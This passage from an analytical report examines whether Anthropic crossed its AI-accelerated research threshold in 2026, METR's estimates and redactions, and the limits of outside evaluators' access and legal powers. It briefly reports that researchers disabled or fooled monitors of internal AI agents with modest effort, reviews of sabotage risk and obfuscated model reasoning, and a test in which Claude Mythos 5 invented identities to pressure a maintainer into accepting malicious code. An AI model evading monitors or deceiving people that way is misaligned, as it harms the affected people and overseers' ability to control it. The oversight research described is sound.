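| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" |

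By the August report, Anthropic had already become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, and Anthropic's most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought its models had been a key reason the faster trend continued into 2026.

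On 2 November, Anthropic still said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic was relying on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Eight days later, Anthropic deleted the sentence about current models and announced it had met the threshold, while continuing to assess the data. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

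The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. In the system card Anthropic was judging one model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, while in the prospectus it was judging where its research as a whole was heading. But a reader who saw only the system card would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, one day before it told investors the opposite.

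### The figure behind the August wording

METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

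An increase of about 1.5% would take 1.97 to 2, so the break-even value was very close. The public could not have known this, because "less than a factor of 2" is equally true of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.97. With the ninefold baseline, those rates mean yearly gains of about 14-fold, 27-fold and 76-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

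Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic had some reason to choose "less than" because it believed the central estimate was probably too high. Still, the sentence left out how close the estimate was to 2 and Anthropic's view that the true figure might be higher than 2. Anthropic might not have wanted rivals to see the exact figures, but it is hard to see what they could have learned if it had said that a figure above 2 was plausible.

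### How METR made its own estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how fast AECI scores had risen before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Using these scores meant that METR did not have to rely on staff opinion, as Anthropic had in its February survey.

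The data included models that Anthropic had never released, which were dated by when most employees gained access. Including them matters because a model can help with research inside the company long before its public release, or even if it is never released. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

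METR's main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In one of them, which included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR offered two explanations for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

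The table converts these rates into yearly gains, using the ninefold baseline in Anthropic's policy. The conversion assumes that each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, which may not be true over the whole scale.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend | Yearly gain, if the old gain was ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 11-fold |
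| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Indicator in Anthropic's private report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 585-fold |

Treating the confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the true figure for AECI is above 2. That accounts only for the statistical uncertainty in the main analysis. The choice of method matters at least as much, because the alternatives span a wider range than the interval, and a larger sample would not show which of them is right.

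METR separately made an overall judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. METR's own team did not fully agree on this judgement, which also drew on internal evidence that Anthropic did not let METR publish, including most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore argue about the 1.9, but they have to take the step from 1.9 to "around 2" largely on trust.

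METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

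METR listed several ways its estimate could be too high. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, or its newer models may be overfitted to the benchmarks. Progress may also have sped up only on tasks that a program or another model can grade, and not on the messier work that takes up much of a researcher's time. But METR thought the true acceleration could be higher if AI was closer to automating research than it appeared. The benchmarks in AECI are also becoming saturated.

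### Comparing the estimate with the policy's wording

A pace of "around 2" seems to put Anthropic on the threshold, but METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared the current pace with that of an earlier period. Anthropic also requires a comparison with the pace it would expect today without significant help from AI, which may be higher than the earlier pace if other things have improved too.

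Suppose the current pace is r times the old one, and AI accounts for a share s of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be

1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)

In METR's central estimate, progress is twice as fast as before (r = 2) and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (s = 0.8). Without AI, progress would then run at 1.2 times the old pace, so Anthropic would fall short of the 2.4 times needed for AI to have doubled it. If AI's share stays at 80% as the pace rises, the required pace is about 2.7 times the old one, because the contribution of other factors grows too. The general formula is r = 2s/(2s − 1), which gives 2.25 for a share of 90% and exactly 2 if AI is the only cause. At a share of 50% or less, no pace would be high enough.

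METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 3, so 2.7 is well within its range. But on this strict reading, its central estimate puts Anthropic below the threshold. Anthropic could instead take "the rate we'd expect" to mean a continuation of the old trend, so that a pace of 2 is enough. It has not told investors which reading it used in November. A reviewer should ask, because with METR's central figures, the reading determines whether Anthropic meets the threshold.

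The policy also refers to aggregate capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. If progress on messy tasks has sped up less, the aggregate figure is lower than 2. Nobody has a comparable index of messy tasks, so the size of this correction is unknown.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed by July

Alongside its estimate, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

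These positions are compatible, because something with a 35% chance of being true is plausible but more likely false than true. The researchers had to settle how much doubt is acceptable when claiming that a threshold has not been crossed. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it acted before it had an answer. By that standard, Anthropic should have treated the acceleration threshold as crossed in July. If a crossing counts only when it is more likely than not, most of the people who had seen the evidence would have supported Anthropic's August verdict. Under the policy, the cause of a doubling need only be plausible, but there is no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

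The November announcement does not show that the August verdict was wrong, because Anthropic said it was relying on expectations of future models, and its pace may have increased between July and November. The index is more relevant to July. METR dated the change in trend to October 2025, so the faster progress had been under way for about nine months when the August report's coverage ended.

### Cotra's argument that it has crossed

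Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than METR's official documents and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra argues that METR's findings meet the policy's conditions. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible. Cotra published this on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's announcement.

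Cotra also calculated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves if METR is right. The calculation has three steps.

Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms and designs. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, so algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. The example in Anthropic's policy gives 3 because algorithms supply half of normal progress in that example. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

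Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a)

If the two inputs matter equally, a is 0.5, and labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speedup. To make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast, AI would have to make researchers' labour 4 to 9 times as productive.

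Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work than the last. Anthropic cannot hire people fast enough to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speedup may be about tenfold, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. With a tenfold speedup, each researcher would do ten days' worth of everything in a day, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. This would help more than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

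The second step is the most sensitive to its assumptions. Tripling algorithmic progress would take a labour speedup of 4.8 if labour mattered more than compute and a were 0.7, but about 39 if a were 0.3. Nobody has published a measurement of this exponent at Anthropic, so the range of 4 to 9 rests on a guess that the two inputs matter equally.

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the overall pace from a claim about researchers' productivity. With Cotra's equal weights, and algorithms supplying half of normal progress, speeding up labour by a factor of u makes the overall pace (1 + √u)/2 times normal, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

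| Labour speedup | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimated their own speedup at about 12x. METR gave these reports little weight. They came from Slack polls that people answered without much thought, and EconoTimes describes 12x as the high end of the estimates.

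Evidence from code output points the same way but supports a much smaller number. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming a line of code was still worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. If researchers' output only slightly more than doubled, the overall pace of progress would rise to only about 1.2 times what it was, but Kwa's result is a minimum, so the speedup could be much larger.

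Other informed observers had expected something near that lower figure. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold labour speedup very unlikely. If METR's estimate and Cotra's calculation are both roughly right, these forecasts were far too low. But the forecasts are also a reason for caution, because a result that requires a tenfold speedup needs better evidence than one that requires a doubling.

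The labour calculation is weaker evidence than it might seem for the policy's last condition, that the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. Cotra expects the gains to compound, because better models speed up research on their successors, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But in Cotra's model, AI's contribution has to grow just to keep the pace steady. If the growing help from AI only offset the growing difficulty of the work, Anthropic could stay at twice its old pace without accelerating further. Outsiders cannot judge which effect is stronger, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

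### Other explanations for the faster trend

Several commentators accepted that Anthropic's scores had risen faster but doubted that AI was the reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made the most detailed case in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. This change came from OpenAI's models, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but showed a very similar one in late 2025.

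On this view, Anthropic got the same boost from reasoning training as OpenAI, about a year later. If AI assistance had since doubled the pace again, the leading company should now be moving about four times as fast as the original trend, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) offers some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

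METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then. A steady, faster trend cannot settle this, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its 2024 change. A further acceleration in 2027 would be harder to explain as a delayed effect of reasoning training. So would records showing that AI had found or tested many of the improvements in recent models. METR may have seen evidence of that kind, but the public version does not include its reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

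If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, it also affects the baseline. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest extended progress "we've observed" without significant help from AI, but does not specify whose progress counts. If OpenAI's faster period counts, the baseline is roughly double Anthropic's own old rate, and Anthropic's current pace would be only slightly above the baseline, far less than twice as high.

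In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user, dprkay, questioned the shape of the trend by redrawing METR's chart with different selections of models. The data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. As a rough illustration, if the earlier trend was about 15 points a year, the current trend of about 29 that dprkay cites could reflect steady growth at nearly twice the old rate. It could also reflect growth at 1.63 times the old rate, or about 24.5 points a year, plus a single jump of 4.5 points. Only in the first case could a near-doubling be expected to continue.

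METR had addressed the possibility of a jump with no change in the trend, and Mowshowitz agrees that the internal models rule that out. But with so few models, a reviewer cannot easily tell a jump plus a smaller acceleration from a larger acceleration alone. The smaller acceleration would leave Anthropic well below a doubling, and the larger one would leave it just short.

### Auditing an expectation

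All these disagreements concern past progress. METR could recalculate the 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, and dprkay could redraw a published chart. Someone who thinks the old trend was steeper can show how that changes the result. Outsiders cannot do the same for the determination of 10 November, because Anthropic based it on models that do not exist yet or are unknown outside the company.

The prospectus does not identify those models, and it gives no figure or date for the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts of how future models would perform but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. A reviewer therefore cannot test the assumptions, find a break-even value or compare the forecast with an independent one. Waiting may not settle the question either, because Anthropic's expectation, like Google's cyber warning, has no end date. If progress in 2027 is only 1.5 times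 the old rate, Anthropic could say that the doubling is still coming.

Anthropic nevertheless has a good reason to count expectations, because a threshold meant as an early warning has to allow for forecasts. It told investors that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and the index illustrates the problem. Suppose a company's pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30. After two months, its newest model is only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After six months the gap is 7.5 points and much harder to dismiss, but by then the company has done half a year of research at the faster pace. If it waits for three generations of models before it is sure, the delay is longer still.

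If Anthropic announced a crossing too early, the result would mostly be extra precautions, which are worth taking even when a crossing is much less likely than not, if the possible harm is large enough. An announcement in a prospectus could also appeal to investors who want to buy into the company with the fastest research, as the DoNews article points out. But in the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that its people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of its work, and it could have left that out if it merely wanted to impress investors.

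Anthropic could let METR check its expectation without describing its methods. It could give METR a dated forecast such as "There is a 70% chance that our best internal model on 1 May will score at least 12 points more on AECI than our best model today", together with the two baseline rates it used. Over six months, the old trend in the example above would add 7.5 points and a doubled one would add 15, so the result would be useful evidence of whether the pace had doubled, though one model would not be conclusive. METR could later publish whether the forecast came true without revealing any scores.

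A dated forecast would also help readers judge the August verdict. When the report's coverage ended on 15 July, the policy already said that an expected doubling was enough, so Anthropic needed to consider its forecasts as well as its measurements. If its forecasts already showed a doubling in July, Anthropic had met its own threshold almost four months before it told anyone. If they first showed one in the autumn, the August verdict may have been reasonable at the time. Anthropic has not published the dates of its internal forecasts, which would show which of these happened.

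## Reviewers' access and independence, and developers' legal duties

METR could recalculate Anthropic's figure of 1.97 because Anthropic had shown it a private report. Everyone else saw only the phrase "less than a factor of 2". How much a reviewer can check depends largely on what the developer agrees to show, and so far the law gives private reviewers almost no right to see more.

### What each kind of access allows

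| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can do | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Check the reasoning, compare versions of a threshold, score dated forecasts, and work out break-even values from published figures | That the developer ran its tests as described and did not drop the worrying ones |
| Access to a model | Rerun tests, try better elicitation, and make an independent estimate of that model's ability | What the developer's own tests found, and what its unreleased models can do |
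| Internal data and staff interviews | Trace figures back to records, ask about missing tests, and measure trends that include unreleased models | That the records are complete and the staff speak freely |

Anyone can do a good deal of useful work with public documents alone, such as calculating how wide the uncertainty was in Anthropic's nine-person planning trial or noticing that a threshold changed. But a public report contains only the tests that the developer chose to mention, and a reader can't ask about the rest.

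Access to a model lets the reviewer replace some of the developer's results with new ones. Charnock and colleagues, who argued for deeper access, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, which people tend to lump together. At the lowest of their three levels, evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but learn very little else. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information about it. At the highest, evaluators can examine the model fully and get comprehensive information about it.

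Real reviews don't always fit on that ladder. In autumn 2026, METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it neither asked to try those models nor got the chance. That was a sensible choice for a question about the pace of research, because the records were more informative than a few weeks of testing would have been. But if the review had been assessing a claim about biological weapons, not testing the models would have left a large gap in the evidence.

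Internal access is most valuable when a reviewer can ask follow-up questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that would make the model's written reasoning look more innocent than it was. Anthropic replied that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, which nobody could have found by reading the first draft or testing the model. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

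Something similar happened in early 2026, when METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR downgraded its objection as a result. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments.

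In the 2025 pilot, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is only mildly reassuring.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, the auditor examines the company as a whole, sees more non-public information and takes less on trust. The third and fourth are for cases where the company may be actively trying to deceive the auditor, and the fourth calls for continuous verification. METR's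 2025 pilot was close to the first level, and METR acknowledged that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. The autumn 2026 assessment had some features of the second level, though it addressed a single question about the company.

The levels are useful because two reviews can reach the same verdict from very different evidence. One reviewer might spend eleven weeks inside the company before agreeing that the risk is low, while another might agree after an afternoon reading the company's report.

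### The terms of METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic more often than any other developer, under terms that changed from one review to the next. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the internal version of the August report. Two weeks later, METR published the assessment of Anthropic's pace, which drew on far more information. The table compares four of the reviews.

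| Subject and date published | What METR saw | Time | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal critique of it, sample test data, written and spoken answers, one structured interview | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement; Anthropic changed nothing | Anthropic's checklist answers and the redacted parts of its report |
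| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, an internal review, some monitoring results | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Could redact or veto; did neither | Much of the internal evidence behind Anthropic's report |
| Misaligned models, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | A short review; METR has not counted the days | Could redact or veto; did neither | The unredacted Risk Report |
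| Pace of AI progress, November 2026 | Private Risk Report, scores of unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Could redact any non-public information; METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A right to veto is more worrying than a right to redact, because a veto can be used to suppress an unfavourable review entirely. In the spring of 2026, METR and Anthropic reduced this danger by having Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why. METR also said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

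Even without a developer veto, a review can change a lot before publication. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in between. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but someone who read only the final review would think the company's original reasoning was stronger than it was. METR avoided this problem in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of a report before and after its corrections.

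By November, METR had more access than ever, but readers got a smaller share of what it had learned. This may happen again, because access to more sensitive information tends to produce more material that a company will want to remove.

### Redaction

Anthropic also redacted parts of its own sabotage reports in 2025 and 2026, and METR saw the missing passages. METR judged the redactions on their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the company. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Four concerned intellectual property or commercially sensitive facts, and Anthropic made the fifth for public safety. METR thought that disclosing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought part of one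 could have stayed in. The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions.

The November assessment fails the last of those criteria, since METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October 2026, it had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR used that right and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR could not discuss.

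Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they cannot repeat METR's reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. This matters because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another team with the same material might have settled on 1.5 instead of 2, so the public has to rely partly on METR's judgement.

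Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make it harder for outsiders to verify METR's conclusions. He defended them on the grounds that the missing material had commercial value and might help rival laboratories speed up. That is a serious argument, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing information that speeds it up further would add to the danger. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given deletion served when Anthropic alone decides what to remove.

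METR could state how far the private evidence moved its estimate without revealing the evidence itself. Suppose the public data alone imply a 40% chance that the pace has more than doubled, and the private evidence raises METR's figure to 60%. The private evidence has then multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 2:3 to 3:2. A reader who half-trusts METR's reading of that evidence could multiply by 1.5 instead (the square root of 2.25), which gives even odds, or 50%. Stating the shift would at least separate what readers can check from what they have to take on trust. A second reviewer with the same access would help more, especially if the two wrote down their conclusions before comparing them.

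### Who chooses the reviewer, who pays, and who can stop the work

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. The aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

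Anthropic says that an evaluator should be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. It is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic chose all of these organisations itself. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, under which it helps its clients adopt Claude. The partnership does not necessarily compromise Accenture's evaluations, but readers would want to know which part of Accenture carries them out and how much of its income depends on the partnership.

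Anthropic has little financial leverage over METR. METR is funded mostly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. However, it accepts large amounts of free computing tokens from developers, including for the November assessment. One member of the assessment team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict checked that person's work.

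METR does need developers to give it access. It acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor that depends on access has an incentive to keep the client happy, just as one that depends on fees does.

Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result, but Anthropic did narrow a review of itself. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must publicly disclose the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit. AI developers have no equivalent duty concerning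 their evaluators.

METR went further in the developers' favour in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR offered companies a "silent exit", meaning that they could withdraw without METR announcing it. METR also left some supporting details out of the public report without noting the omissions, because it judged that they did not affect its conclusions. METR says that its need for good working relationships shaped this design.

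The option to withdraw may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it makes the published results harder to interpret. Suppose five companies join a pilot and the one with the worst findings leaves. Readers see four fairly reassuring assessments and can't tell that there was a fifth. A public list of participants, fixed at the start, would prevent this, though fewer companies might join.

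### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to contradict their employer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

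The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company's complaint was about how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals were discouraging open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. A company can have good reasons to control how information reaches an evaluator, since even a trusted evaluator may leak it, and an employee who breaks its rules may have good intentions. A company can also apply a legitimate rule most strictly to the people whose information is least welcome.

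Either way, the effect on other employees could be large. Suppose ten people know that a developer left an alarming test out of its report, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.8^10). If fear for their jobs cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. An evaluator can partly guard against this by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may discuss, and by choosing whom to interview. In its 2025 pilot, METR could contact Anthropic employees privately, but this led to few interviews.

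### Outside review at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's list of updates gives a rough idea of which developers outsiders have examined. From October 2025 to early November 2026, it includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic alone, three of OpenAI alone and none of Google alone. The list omits METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes, but a few such omissions could not explain so large an imbalance.

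METR's work with OpenAI has mostly been testing models before release. It evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and put a note on independence at the top of its report because OpenAI's staff had a role in reviewing the text. It later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests provide a valuable independent estimate of what a model can do, but they don't cover how OpenAI's committee reached a verdict from its own evidence.

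METR came closer to that in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. It recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to judge the danger, and later published the recommendations along with OpenAI's response. Commenting before the results are final is one of the more useful things a reviewer can do, because the developer can still fix the tests.

Some outside work at both companies has examined safeguards rather than thresholds. In October 2026 METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. A METR researcher had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at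 Anthropic, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered his or her notes and planning, as they would cover a model's reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

Google DeepMind has less of this on the public record. It took part in METR's industry pilot. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given early access to the UK's AISI and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research and other firms. Readers learned that these assessments existed but could not compare them with Google's own conclusions about its critical levels.

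### Government testers

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and they can handle information about weapons that a private evaluator should not see. AISI has tested models from all three companies, and its work on token budgets shows that it can improve on the developers' methods. It can also find behaviour that the developer missed. In one AISI test, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI said it found no evidence of real-world harm.

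AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Neither does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 under an earlier name. Because both rely on goodwill, they share some of METR's problem, since a developer that dislikes their findings can be slower to provide its next model. Companies have since made broader promises. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets the company choose the evaluator and set the terms.

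The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

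### Laws on forecasts

Of the laws and codes that now apply to frontier developers, only the EU's directly address forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must define risk tiers, at least some of them by capability. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. Developers must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

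This is nearly what a reviewer would ask for. A developer that wrote "60% by June 2027, assuming training compute keeps tripling each year" would give the Commission a forecast to score and an assumption to vary. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search properly but find no qualified evaluator.

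Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused, although a company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The code's value to outsiders is limited more by secrecy. The full framework goes to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, so the AI Office should hold dated estimates from each of them. Those estimates could become the best record of developers' forecasts, but outsiders will not be able to use it unless the Office publishes the results.

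### Laws on what developers say about safety

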